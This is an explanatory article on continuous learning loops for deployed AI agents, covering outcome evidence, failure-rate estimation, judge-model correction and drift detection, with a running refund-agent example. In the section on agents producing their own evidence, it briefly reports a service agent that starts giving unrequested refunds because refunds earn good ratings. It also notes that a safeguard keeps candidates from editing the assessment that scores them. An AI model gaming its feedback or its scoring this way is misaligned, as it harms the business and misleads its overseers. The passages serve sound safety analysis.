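# Continuous learning loops for deployed AI agents: from outcome data to tested and released changes

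## What a learning loop for a deployed agent consists of

A learning loop for an AI agent is a procedure that uses the record of the agent's past work to change how it does future work. An agent here is a language model with instructions, memory, tools and a workflow that let it carry out multi-step tasks, such as repairing a program or settling a complaint. Once a company deploys an agent to real users, evidence accumulates about which tasks went well and which went badly. Products, policies and customers also change, so an agent that worked well at first may later work less well. Operators build learning loops to keep up with these changes and to fix faults that were there from the start.

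For example, an online shop might use a customer-service agent to decide refunds. When a customer writes in, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff. If the agent handles 10,000 of these tasks a day and fails on 5% of them, it fails 500 times a day. It wrongly refuses some refunds and wrongly pays others, and the shop isn't told which ones.

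### The parts that can change

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving agents, divides an agent into a foundation model and a harness. The model does the reading, reasoning and writing, and its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. The harness is the software and text around the model. For the refund agent, it includes the prompt (standing instructions on tone, policy and limits), the memory (notes from earlier cases), skills (written procedures, such as one for damaged parcels), tools (the order database and the payment system) and the workflow. The workflow sets the order of the steps and refers any refund above a certain amount to staff. The model and harness together are the agent's configuration, and the configuration now serving customers is the current version.

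*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) expresses one step of learning as θ′ = f(θ, τ, r). Here θ is the agent's current model, memory, tools and workflow, τ is the trajectory (the sequence of situations and actions in a task), r is the feedback on it, and θ′ is the agent after the change. The formula allows the model to stay the same while other parts change. Most discussion of continual learning has nevertheless been about weights, according to Chase's *Continual learning for AI agents* (2026).

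The rest of the configuration can matter a great deal. *SkillOpt-Lite* (Shen, Li and Zhang, 2026) edited only the skill text and harness around GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model. The model's accuracy on SpreadsheetBench, a set of spreadsheet tasks, rose from 29.9% to 77.6%, a gain of nearly 48 points. The much larger GPT-5.5 started less than 8 points above the small model, at 37.4%. These low starting scores suggest that the original set-up served both models badly and that a well-tuned agent would have less to gain.

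A small edit can also do harm. On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming agent, Claude Code, to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 words. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3% drop, and the company removed the line on 20 April. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the model's weights stayed the same throughout.

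### Once round the loop

Suppose the shop extends its return period from 30 days to 60 on 1 November. Someone updates the website but not the agent's prompt, so the agent keeps refusing refunds that the new policy allows.

The loop starts by recording a trace of each finished task (the messages, the tool calls and the decision) and joining it to an outcome, which is whatever evidence exists of how the task ended. Liu and colleagues sort this evidence by source: people's verdicts, direct signals from the environment such as a payment that goes through, and assessments by other AI models. Editing an agent's skills without such evidence can make the agent perform worse. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Chen, 2026), models rewrote expert-written skills for thirty rounds with no task, run or judgement to go by. Agents built on those models then did worse with the rewritten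 skills on every benchmark, by an average of 15 points on SkillsBench. The rewriting moved the text towards what each model would have written from the topic alone, and removed the experts' additional knowledge first.

*Aggregation* computes failure rates from traces and outcomes, both for all tasks and for groups of similar ones. Grouping makes concentrated failures easier to see. If 150 of a day's 10,000 requests concern purchases between 30 and 60 days old, and the agent starts getting all of them wrong, the overall failure rate rises from 5% to only about 6.4%, but the rate for that group is 100%.

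*Drift detection* tracks those rates over time and either raises an alarm or does not. Drift is a change over time in the tasks, the environment, the underlying model or the agent's own behaviour. Here the policy has changed while the agent has stayed the same.

After an alarm, *diagnosis* uses the failing traces to find which part of the configuration is at fault. The part that seems most likely to be at fault may be working properly. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 309 past queries to a customer-service agent that answers from a library of help articles. The agent's search step had the right article among the top 50 in 96.8% of cases, but its ranking step put that article first in only 56.3%. Swapping in a different language model changed the final accuracy by less than one point, which left the ranking step as the part to repair.

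*Proposal* turns the diagnosis into a candidate, a changed configuration that might replace the current version. For the shop, this is a prompt with the new return period. *Testing* then compares the candidate with the current version on a set of test cases. The new prompt may fix the late returns but also start refunding clearance goods, which the policy excludes. A case like this, which the current version handles correctly and the candidate gets wrong, is a regression. The release gate is the set of tests and approvals that a candidate must pass before it serves users.

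A candidate that passes enters *staged release*, usually as a canary, where it serves a small share of real traffic. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a guide to testing changes in language model applications, recommends starting with 5–10% of traffic and monitoring response times, error rates and user feedback for 24 to 48 hours. At 5%, the refund agent's canary would handle 500 tasks a day and fail on about 25 of them if it had the same failure rate as the current version.

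The last step uses these live results to decide whether to *keep or roll back* the candidate. If kept, the candidate is promoted to current version and starts producing the next round of traces. Rollback restores an earlier configuration, but it does not recover money that the canary refunded by mistake, which is one reason to have a gate before the canary. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (2026), on software for robots, makes the general point that a gate inspects a candidate before exposure, whereas rollback can only react afterwards.

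LinkedIn runs a loop much like this one. *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (Wang, Tu et al., 2026) describes a support agent whose prompts come from an evolutionary search. A program combines and alters candidate prompts, scores them, keeps the best and filters out any that violate a business rule. New prompts and retrieval settings must pass regression checks and go out in stages, and the previous version must stay available for rollback. The loop does not retrain the model. In a two-week trial that split users at random, the share of product questions and technical queries resolved without a human rose from 33.7% to 42.7%, and the share of cancellation requests resolved without a human rose from 61.9% to 66.6%.

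The trial compared the new system with LinkedIn's older agent, which had a hand-written prompt. The two systems differed in several ways, including how they searched for information. The loop usually runs weekly, so the two-week trial allowed time for only a couple of cycles. The trial is good evidence that the new system beat the old one, but it provides little evidence of what a loop gains by running for months.

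### Three time scales

Memory can change while the agent is in use. The harness in *Prime Agent* (2026) stores behavioural notes, facts and procedures, edits them between turns, and records what prompted each edit so that someone can undo it. It cannot edit the base prompt. If the refund agent notes that a courier has lost a load of parcels, the note can shape its next reply, leaving no time for a canary release. Not everything an agent stores counts as learning. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) includes learning procedures that later runs reuse, but excludes merely appending logs under fixed rules.

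Edits to prompts and skills take hours or days. At LinkedIn, one cycle takes about that long. Cycles run weekly, but a content refresh or a detected regression can start one early. When people wrote the prompts by hand, an iteration for one line of business could take weeks.

Weight updates take from hours to weeks. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, produces a new checkpoint (a saved set of weights) every five hours. Even a small update can reduce accuracy. *Pioneer Agent* (2026) presents a system that retrains small models in production. In one episode, the system added 17 training examples to fix two remaining errors on CLINC150, a test of sorting requests by intent, but accuracy fell from 99.3% to 98.5% and the system rolled back the change.

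A weight update at Cursor can arrive sooner than a prompt edit at LinkedIn, so speed alone does not distinguish the kinds of change. Ease of inspection distinguishes them better. Wei and colleagues observe that anyone can read two versions of an instruction side by side, while explaining why two checkpoints behave differently may take further controlled experiments. Many operators cannot update weights at all, because they reach their model through a supplier's interface. LinkedIn's engineers avoided retraining because support knowledge changes too quickly for it.

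Some accounts, such as *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), distinguish only between rapid adaptation without training and lasting updates to a model's parameters, which puts memory and prompts in the same category. Anyone who has to release changes safely needs to separate the two, because a memory note written in the middle of a conversation usually can't wait for a test the way a prompt edit can.

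### Loops that run by themselves and loops that wait for people

In a self-running loop, software takes a candidate through every step up to promotion, while in a human-approved loop someone at the shop reads the changed prompt and the test results, then approves or rejects the change. Wei and colleagues count both as self-evolution, provided that the system builds or selects its revisions from its own runs and that later runs load them. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) described full autonomy as still "an aspirational goal rather than the current norm".

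Proposing a change is separate from approving it. A capable coding agent can diagnose and patch its own harness, according to *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026), but an agent built on a small or specialised model needs an outside program to do it. People can also help propose changes. At the company that Wu and colleagues describe, human reviewers work with AI to turn failed conversations into corrected labels and training examples. The resulting updates must perform well on held-out conversations, which were not used to produce them.

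The boundary can also move over time. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system for auditing waybills, the documents that travel with freight. Human auditors check every case, as they did before the agent was introduced, so collecting correct answers takes no extra work. Once there are five or more similar errors, the system revises its rules, typically one or two at a time, and checks the revision against past cases. As accuracy improves, cases in which the agent is confident can gradually skip human review. This saves labour, but the system then stops receiving independent answers for those cases, and no auditor is there to catch the agent's mistakes in them.

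### Where the idea comes from

Learning loops for agents build on older practices. Companies that run spam filters and fraud detectors have long retrained them periodically on recent data, because spammers and fraudsters change their methods. Software teams developed continuous delivery, the practice of putting every change through automated tests and releasing it in small, reversible steps. Canary releases and rollback come from continuous delivery, and *AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same release engineering to agents.

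The idea of a program that improves itself is older than language models. Wei and colleagues trace it to EURISKO and the Gödel Machine. EURISKO, which Douglas Lenat described in 1983, revised its own rules of thumb. The Gödel Machine, which Jürgen Schmidhuber designed in 2003, would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would help. Present-day loops rely on measured results instead of proof, so the quality of the measurements limits how well they can work.

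### The agent produces its own evidence

The central difficulty is that the measurements come from the system being changed. Wei and colleagues write the update as Hₖ = Update(Hₖ₋₁, Bₖ), where H is the harness and Bₖ is a batch of runs that the old harness, Hₖ₋₁, generated. Changing the harness therefore also changes the next batch.

The refund agent's own decisions prevent some evidence from ever existing. When the agent refuses a refund and the customer leaves, the shop doesn't find out what would have happened if it had paid. If the agent passes every awkward case to staff, its traces contain no attempts at those cases. Similarly, when a spam filter deletes messages unread, nobody finds out whether they were spam. The agent also changes how customers behave, because those who discover that a certain phrase gets them a refund will use it.

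The available evidence is biased, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain, while one whom it wrongly pays is likely to be pleased. Shao and colleagues give the example of a service agent whose memory comes to link refunds with good feedback, so it starts offering refunds to people who haven't asked for them. Each refund earns another good rating, which goes into the memory as further evidence for refunding. In ordinary training, engineers choose the data and can correct this kind of bias beforehand. Shao and colleagues list the loss of that control among the distinctive risks of agents that learn from their own activity.

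A partial safeguard is to prevent the agent from changing how it is scored. In Wei and colleagues' scheme, a candidate version of the agent may revise its own internal checks but not the final assessment that scores it. This protects the scoring, but the current version still strongly influences which cases are available to score.

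## Measuring outcomes in use and adding them up

A deployed agent's failure rate is estimated from uneven evidence. For the refund agent, the shop can check its payment system, collect customers' ratings, watch what customers do next, have staff review cases, or have another model grade them. These sources cover different tasks and have different errors, so the choice of source affects which changes look like improvements.

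### Kinds of evidence

The most direct way to measure an outcome is to check the resulting state. For example, after an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way, a program can look up whether the payment system recorded one for that order and amount. This check catches an agent that promises refunds without issuing them, and it takes little enough compute to run on every task. It doesn't catch refunds that violate the policy.

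Technical errors are also easy to count but give an incomplete picture of outcomes. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor sorts its programming agent's failed tool calls by cause, such as wrong arguments from the model or a vendor outage. Cursor always treats errors of unknown cause as bugs. Expected errors raise an alarm only when they rise well above the usual level for that tool and that model. Heule and Katz treat these counts as signs of possible trouble, not as a measure of whether the agent did a good job.

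Explicit ratings, such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, come from the person who wanted the task done, but few people give them. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks, 372 developers rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%, and only about 2% of conversations contained any rating. A rating can also reflect something other than the agent's performance. For example, a customer may give a thumbs-down when the agent correctly refuses to refund a clearance item.

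Implicit behaviour is what users do without being asked for feedback. Cursor's "Keep Rate" is the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's codebase after fixed intervals. Cursor also uses a language model to check the user's next message for signs of success, such as moving on to the next feature, or failure, such as pasting an error trace. It has used both signals to compare versions of its Composer 1.5 model in live trials. For the refund agent, the nearest equivalents are a second contact about the same order and a request to speak to a person.

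Users' behaviour provides data on more tasks than their ratings do. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the sentiment of developers' follow-up messages. It labelled about 8% of turns as positive or negative, 13 times the share that had a rating. The labels matched human readers' judgements in 75% of the cases checked. The model often labelled pasted error messages as angry, so the researchers had to separate them from the user's own words and score the messages again.

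Even an accurate sentiment label measures whether the user is satisfied, not whether the answer is correct. A developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or happy with a subtly wrong one. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) examines poorly written requests and refusals by the model as other possible causes of negative follow-ups. Refusals are a serious complication for the refund agent because its job includes refusing some refund requests.

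Human reviewers who know the policy can judge the agent's decision, including a refund that pleased the customer but broke the rules. However, they are expensive and disagree with each other. Judge models, which are language models that grade an agent's work, can cover every task at low cost, but they also make errors.

AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP04 Maintain feedback control loops for continuous improvement* recommends combining automated quality scores, explicit feedback, behaviour and business results, because each reveals failures that the others miss. An Airbnb experiment reported in *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) supports this advice. The researchers trained a model to draft support replies, using the drafts that staff preferred. The model's helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 0.123 to 0.109. When the researchers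 also filtered the training data by whether staff had adopted the draft, helpfulness reached only 0.718, but the citation score rose to 0.137.

### Late outcomes and silent users

Some outcomes arrive long after the task. A customer whom the agent wrongly refuses may not complain until the following week, so a new version will look better the day after its release than it will two weeks later. To compare two versions fairly, the shop has to track their tasks for the same length of time. It might count only complaints made within seven days of a task, and include only tasks that are at least seven days old. Cursor's fixed intervals serve the same purpose. A longer window catches more late failures but delays every decision.

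Most users give no feedback, so the operator has to decide how to count their conversations. Intercom, which sells a customer-service agent called Fin, records a "confirmed resolution" when the customer says the answer was satisfactory and an "assumed resolution" when the customer leaves without asking for more help. Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents* describes a stricter rule for messaging, in which the system waits for 72 hours of inactivity and has an AI model evaluate conversations without customer feedback. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) introduced separate figures for "contained" and "verified" resolutions.

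A customer who gave up and one who was satisfied can leave identical records. In *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), a post on Intercom's user forum, a researcher pointed out that Intercom withdraws a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation, but not if the customer emails or telephones three days later. One forum post doesn't show how often this happens, but the shop could find out by matching contacts on the order number across all its channels. This check matters because a candidate that makes human staff harder to reach would raise the assumed-resolution rate without solving anyone's problem.

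### One attempt and one verdict

In a benchmark, an agent can try the same task repeatedly and get a grade each time. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes deployment as a setting where the agent gets one live run at each task and one piece of feedback from the user. The agent may then update itself before the next task, but it can't retry the previous one, because the user may have moved on.

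In production, the agent handles each case only once, so each outcome is much less informative than repeated runs on a benchmark. An engineer can run a refund case ten times on a benchmark and see that the agent handles it correctly in seven. After a single failure in production, the engineer can't tell whether the agent always gets that case wrong or usually gets it right, or whether another version would have succeeded with the same customer. Comparing versions in production therefore requires large groups of similar tasks.

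Tan and colleagues built a testbed called DEAL to study learning under this restriction. It has 3,800 tasks in AI research and office work that arrive one after another, plus 400 held-out tasks. The score is the learning agent's average gain over a frozen copy of itself on the same tasks. A shop can't have both agents handle the same customer's request, so the closest it can come is to assign customers at random to one or the other.

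The researchers also tried to get more training data from each verdict. Their method saves the agent's working environment before a task and later reruns the task seven times in isolated copies. The original model turns the user's verdict into a marking scheme and grades the extra attempts with it, and the agent trains on those grades. On the research tasks, the agent scored 10.7 points higher than its frozen copy, compared with 5.6 points higher when it trained on the live attempts alone. On the office tasks, it scored 4.5 points higher, whereas training on the live attempts alone lowered the score by 0.4 points. The method still beat the frozen copy when half the verdicts were missing, and also when the researchers set the rate of misleading feedback at 80%.

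The user in these experiments was a program with a hidden marking scheme, a setup that Tan and colleagues call an idealised simplification. Conversations would also be harder to rerun than tasks on office files, because on a second attempt the refund agent might ask a question that the real customer never answered.

### From single outcomes to a failure rate

The first step in adding up outcomes is to link each one to the exact configuration that did the task. AWS lists collecting ratings without linking them to a prompt version as a common mistake, because nobody can then tell which change caused an improvement. If a customer complains on Thursday about a refund handled on Monday, the complaint should be recorded against the version that handled the refund. If the agent edits its own memory between tasks, a version number doesn't fully identify the configuration, so the trace should also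 include a copy of the memory from the time of the task.

The next step is to split the outcomes by task type. Suppose the refund agent fails on 1% of plain returns and 21% of disputed ones, and that disputes become more common after Christmas:

| | Plain returns | Disputed returns | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day in October | 80 failures in 8,000 (1%) | 420 failures in 2,000 (21%) | 500 failures in 10,000 (5%) |
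| A day in January | 60 failures in 6,000 (1%) | 840 failures in 4,000 (21%) | 900 failures in 10,000 (9%) |

The overall failure rate nearly doubles although the agent is no worse at either kind of task. The shop can remove the effect of the changed mix by applying each day's failure rates to October's mix, which gives 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5% on both days. It still needs the raw 9%, because 400 more customers a day are getting the wrong result. A change in mix can also hide worse performance. If disputes fell to 10% of tasks while the failure rate on them rose to 25%, the overall rate would drop to 3.4%.

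Outcomes also need weights when the shop is more likely to have evidence about some tasks than others. Suppose 200 of a day's 10,000 customers complain. Staff review all 200 cases and find 150 real failures. They also review a random 196 of the other 9,800 cases and find seven. Pooling the two samples gives 157 failures in 396 cases, or 40%. But each randomly chosen case represents 50 cases, so the seven failures represent 350, and the estimated total is 500 failures in 10,000 cases, or 5%. This estimate depends heavily on seven cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 8.5%. An estimate of 7% the next day would not yet be a good reason to think that anything had changed.

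Ratings are harder to weight because users choose whether to give one. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback for Large Language Model Quality* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) groups conversations by topic and weights each topic by its share of all conversations instead of its share of the ratings. For topics with few ratings, the model pulls the estimate towards the overall average. The basic correction assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to rate, which is often false.

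Without that assumption, the ratings alone can't show what share of tasks went well. Suppose 1,000 tasks get 10 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down. If 3% of both happy and unhappy customers leave a rating, a third of the tasks went well. But if 20% of unhappy customers and 1.1% of happy ones leave a rating, the same counts mean that about 90% of the tasks went well.

Morandi and Viswanathan tested their method by adding simulated rating habits to UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and treating GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the ratings was 25 to 43 percentage points off. Versions of their model with no prior knowledge of users' rating habits were 22 to 33 points off, little better than no correction. A version given rough figures for how often users give a thumbs-up, and how far thumbs-down outnumber thumbs-up, came within 4 to 13 points. They also cite a production system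 that scored 34% on raw ratings and 83% after correction, but the 83% is their own earlier estimate, so it doesn't independently confirm the method. A shop could learn more about its customers' rating habits by surveying a random sample of them.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

A judge model's errors can be estimated and partly removed. Its sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and its specificity is the share of successful tasks that it passes. To estimate both, staff grade a calibration set, a sample of tasks that the judge has graded too. If θ is the true failure rate, the rate that the judge reports is

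observed rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way and credits it to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for screening tests.

Suppose the refund agent's judge has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 97%, and flags 8% of tasks as failures. The true failure rate is then (0.08 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.77, or about 6.5%. Out of 10,000 tasks, about 650 really failed. The judge caught about 520 of them and wrongly flagged about 280 successful tasks. It would flag about 3% of tasks even if the agent never failed, so an observed rate below 3% makes the corrected rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the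 same correction to a model that decided whether items from different reviews were similar, and sets negative results to zero.

The corrected rate is only as precise as the calibration. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance, which for failure rates is

[p(1 − p)/n + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

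Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of tasks that the judge graded, Se and Sp are sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of real failures and real successes in the calibration set. With 10,000 judged tasks and a calibration set of 100 failures and 100 successes, the 95% interval around 6.5% runs from about 2% to 11%. Nearly all of the width comes from uncertainty about the specificity, so extra human labels should go to successful tasks. Lee and colleagues propose starting with a small pilot, such as ten failures and ten successes, and using the results to decide how to split the remaining labels between the two.

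Human labels can also make the judge unnecessary. If staff graded 1,070 random tasks, they would find about 1,000 successes and 70 failures. Calibrating the judge on these would give a corrected rate accurate to within about 1.7 percentage points, while counting the failures directly would be accurate to within about 1.5. With failures this rare, the judge is worth using only if the shop reuses one calibration for many days or several versions of the agent, which assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same.

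A new writing style could break that assumption. Suppose a candidate writes longer, warmer replies, and the judge starts flagging more of the good ones, so that its specificity falls to 95%. The true failure rate is still 6.5%, but the judge now flags 0.065 × 0.80 + 0.935 × 0.05, or about 9.9% of tasks. The old correction turns this into 8.9%. It enlarges the apparent rise from 1.9 points to 2.4, because the formula divides the error by 0.77.

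Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found much larger distortions in real data. Fiedler compared two language models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate. With Mistral Large as the judge, raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with one shared calibration put it 33 points behind, with an interval that firmly excluded zero. The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, so a smaller J magnifies any mismatch more. The judge's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

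The shop's judge, with a J of 0.77, is far better than that, but two versions of an agent may differ by only a point or two, so a small distortion could still reverse the result. In Fiedler's mathematics test, the two models were within 0.3 points of each other and the judge's J didn't clearly differ between them, yet the shared correction showed a gap of 8.9 points with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J with confidence intervals, along with the difference in J between the systems being compared. To do this, the shop would need staff to grade a fresh sample of the candidate's work before trusting the judge's comparison.

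### NVIDIA's internal assistant

*Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop around NVInfo, an assistant that answers questions from NVIDIA's staff. Over 30,000 employees have access to it, and in a typical week about 800 of them asked a total of about 2,000 questions. A routing model sends each question to one of seven specialised components, such as those for holiday calendars and company policies. A later step rephrases the question before the system searches for documents. The system records the question, the chosen component, the rephrased version, the search results and the prompts, and joins these records to users' ratings.

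In the first three months, the team collected 1,224 ratings, 495 of them negative (thumbs-down). Staff traced 26 of the negative ratings, or 5.25%, to routing errors. For example, the router sent a question about vacation days in Canada to the holiday component instead of the policy component. Staff also checked 250 of the negative cases for rephrasing errors, such as expanding "RESS", the real estate department, to "Resource". The paper reports finding ten, which would be 4% of the 250, but its extrapolated estimate for all 495 is 3.2%. The 5.25% and 3.2% figures are shares of the negative ratings, not failure rates for the whole assistant. The remaining 91.5% of the negative cases fell under "other".

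The team used a judge model to find more routing mistakes. It flagged 140 cases, of which 32 were real errors, so 77% of its flags were false alarms. Shukla and colleagues report that the judge detected errors with 77% accuracy, which seems inconsistent with those counts. The team added the 32 corrections to 729 other examples, removed duplicates, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model to replace the 70-billion-parameter router. The small model matched the large one's 96% accuracy and cut routing time from 0.26 to 0.08 seconds. For rephrasing, a small trained model scored 77.5%, compared with 73.8% for the large model, and cut the time from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds.

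The routing change made the assistant cheaper and faster but no more accurate on the test, which may have been easy. The number of other examples, 729, exactly matches the number of thumbs-up ratings. If they are the same questions, most of the test consisted of cases that had already satisfied a user. The rephrasing test used about 500 synthetic questions. A larger model generated both these questions and the training data from four real failures, so the 3.7-point gain may not carry over to the questions employees ask. Users would not notice much of the extra speed either, because the two changes together save about one second of a typical 12-second response.

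Shukla and colleagues don't report whether the share of negative ratings fell after release. That comparison would have been hard to interpret anyway, because few people left ratings and, as they acknowledge, dissatisfied users were more likely to leave them. Their results show that a team can use complaints to build cheaper components, but not whether employees got better answers.

### Airbnb's support desk

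The "agents" in *Agent-in-the-Loop* are human support staff. An AI system retrieves help documents and drafts two replies to each customer, and the staff member decides what to send. Zhao and colleagues had 40 staff annotate more than 5,000 cases during their normal work, about 11 per person per day. For each case, the staff member recorded which draft they preferred, whether they would use it and why, whether the retrieved documents were relevant, and what knowledge was missing. Human experts and a language model then checked the annotations against what the staff member had told the customer.

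Annotating during the work gave more consistent labels than the previous method of labelling logged cases in spreadsheets and a separate tool. Agreement with the reviewers rose from 0.635 to 0.832 for preferences and from 0.436 to 0.923 for the relevance of documents. In a separate comparison of about 2,000 cases, the exact timing of annotation mattered only for missing knowledge, where agreement was 76.5% when staff recorded it during the conversation and 63.9% when they did so afterwards.

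The team used the annotations to retrain the models that find, rank and write, and the time for an update fell from three months to weeks. The main retrieval results are:

| | Before | Trained on the older kind of labels | Trained on labels from live work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall@75 (share of the relevant documents that appear in the top 75) | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Precision@8 (share of the top eight documents that are relevant) | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

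Zhao and colleagues report relative gains of 11.7% in recall and 14.8% in precision, which are 7.4 and 5.3 percentage points. Retraining on the older kind of labels accounted for 3.6 points of the recall gain and 3.7 of the precision gain, so the new way of collecting labels added the other 3.8 and 1.6 points. The rate at which staff adopted drafts rose by 4.5%.

The comparison somewhat favours the new labels, because the model trained on them learned from the earlier 90% of the annotations and was tested on the most recent 10%, which came from the same staff and labelling tool. The study was also short and left customer satisfaction and time to resolution for future work, so it shows that documents and drafts improved, but not whether customers were better served.

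The design also depends on having a person in every conversation. Staff saw every case, so the loop collected evidence from bad drafts as well as good ones. The refund agent decides most cases alone, so the shop would have to pay reviewers to get comparable labels. Those reviewers would be reading finished conversations, which is when Airbnb's staff were worst at identifying missing knowledge.

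## Detecting drift and deciding when to test again

Once the shop has a daily failure rate, it has to decide which increases are real and what caused them. At 10,000 tasks a day, a rise from 5% to 5.3% could easily be chance, while a lasting rise to 7% means 200 more failures a day. Many outcomes arrive late or never, so the shop also needs to know which changes it can detect without them.

### Where drift comes from

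Drift in the refund agent's work can have four sources. Customers may make new kinds of request, such as asking who will collect a sofa after the shop has started selling them. The shop may change a rule or a tool, as it did when it extended the return period to 60 days. The supplier may change the model behind its interface without telling anyone. Finally, the agent's memory grows, so in June it works from notes it didn't have in May.

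| Source | Can the shop see the change without outcomes? | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| New kinds of request | Yes | The mix of incoming requests |
| Changed rule | Only in its own records | Edits to policy documents |
| Changed tool | Often | Tool errors and new response formats |
| Changed supplier model | Often | Answers to the same short prompt, repeated over time |
| Growing memory | It can see the growth but not the effect | Saved copies of the memory |

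A visible change may be harmless, such as when a sale brings many simple returns that the agent handles well. For risk decisions, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) argues that benign shifts should not trigger costly intervention.

Microsoft monitors the mix of requests in a productivity suite with hundreds of millions of users, whose messages its engineers may not read. Levit, Ledgard and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications*, describe the system. Inside the protected environment, a language model labels each interaction on 21 dimensions, such as the user's intent and the expected length of the output. Only the labels leave that environment. The system totals them daily and compares them with the labels of the offline test set. For each dimension, the score is

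alignment = max(0, 1 − d / d_random)

Here d is the distance between the two distributions, and d_random is the average distance after randomly shuffling the test set's proportions among the categories. Identical distributions score 1, and a test set no closer to real traffic than a shuffled one scores 0. The overall score is a weighted average that gives less weight to dimensions that largely repeat each other.

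The same labels guide a generator that writes new synthetic test requests every week. Levit and colleagues report an overall alignment with real traffic of about 0.9. Since the generator is designed to match traffic on those 21 dimensions, the score mainly shows that it does. A new kind of request that fits the existing labels would go unnoticed. For example, if the shop's labels put sofa collections under "return", the score would stay high even while the agent struggled with them.

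### Comparing two windows

The simplest drift detector compares the failure rate in the latest time window with the rate in an earlier one. Its sensitivity depends on the number of tasks in each window. If the failure rate rises from 5% to 7%, the difference between two full days is about six times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so the shop will almost certainly notice it. Between two hours with about 417 tasks each, the same rise is only 1.2 times the standard error and often looks like noise. With a longer window, the shop can detect smaller changes, but it learns of them later.

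The shop can keep the earlier window fixed as a baseline or move it forward each week. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports simulations in which a fixed baseline raises alarms when agents legitimately learn, while a moving baseline can miss a change that is slow enough. If the refund agent's failure rate rose by 0.1 percentage points a week, no week would look much worse than the last, but the rate would double within a year.

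### The cumulative-sum chart

A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, removes the need to choose a window. E. S. Page published it in 1954 for industrial inspection. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the monitoring of language models as the same kind of problem, in which the aim is to detect a change quickly while limiting false alarms. The chart keeps a running score S, which starts at zero and changes after every task:

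S = max(0, S + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the outcome's probability at the raised failure rate and its probability at the normal rate. With a raised rate of 7% and a normal rate of 5%, a failure adds ln(0.07/0.05) = 0.336, and a success adds ln(0.93/0.95) = −0.021. One failure therefore cancels about 16 successes. At the normal rate there are 19 successes for each failure, so the average step is −0.00339 and S keeps returning to zero. At 7% the average step is +0.00377, and S climbs until it passes a threshold, h, which sets off the alarm.

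The standard approximations for the average waiting times, in tasks, are

time between false alarms ≈ (eʰ − h − 1) / 0.00339

time to detection ≈ (e⁻ʰ + h − 1) / 0.00377

| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42,000 tasks (about 4 days) | 1,060 tasks (about 2.5 hours) |
| 8 | 877,000 tasks (about 88 days) | 1,860 tasks (about 4.5 hours) |

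Raising the threshold from 5 to 8 delays detection by 800 tasks, which means about 16 extra failures, and makes false alarms 21 times rarer. That is worthwhile if each alarm takes up a day of an engineer's time. The approximations ignore how far the last failure pushes S past the threshold, so the true times are slightly longer.

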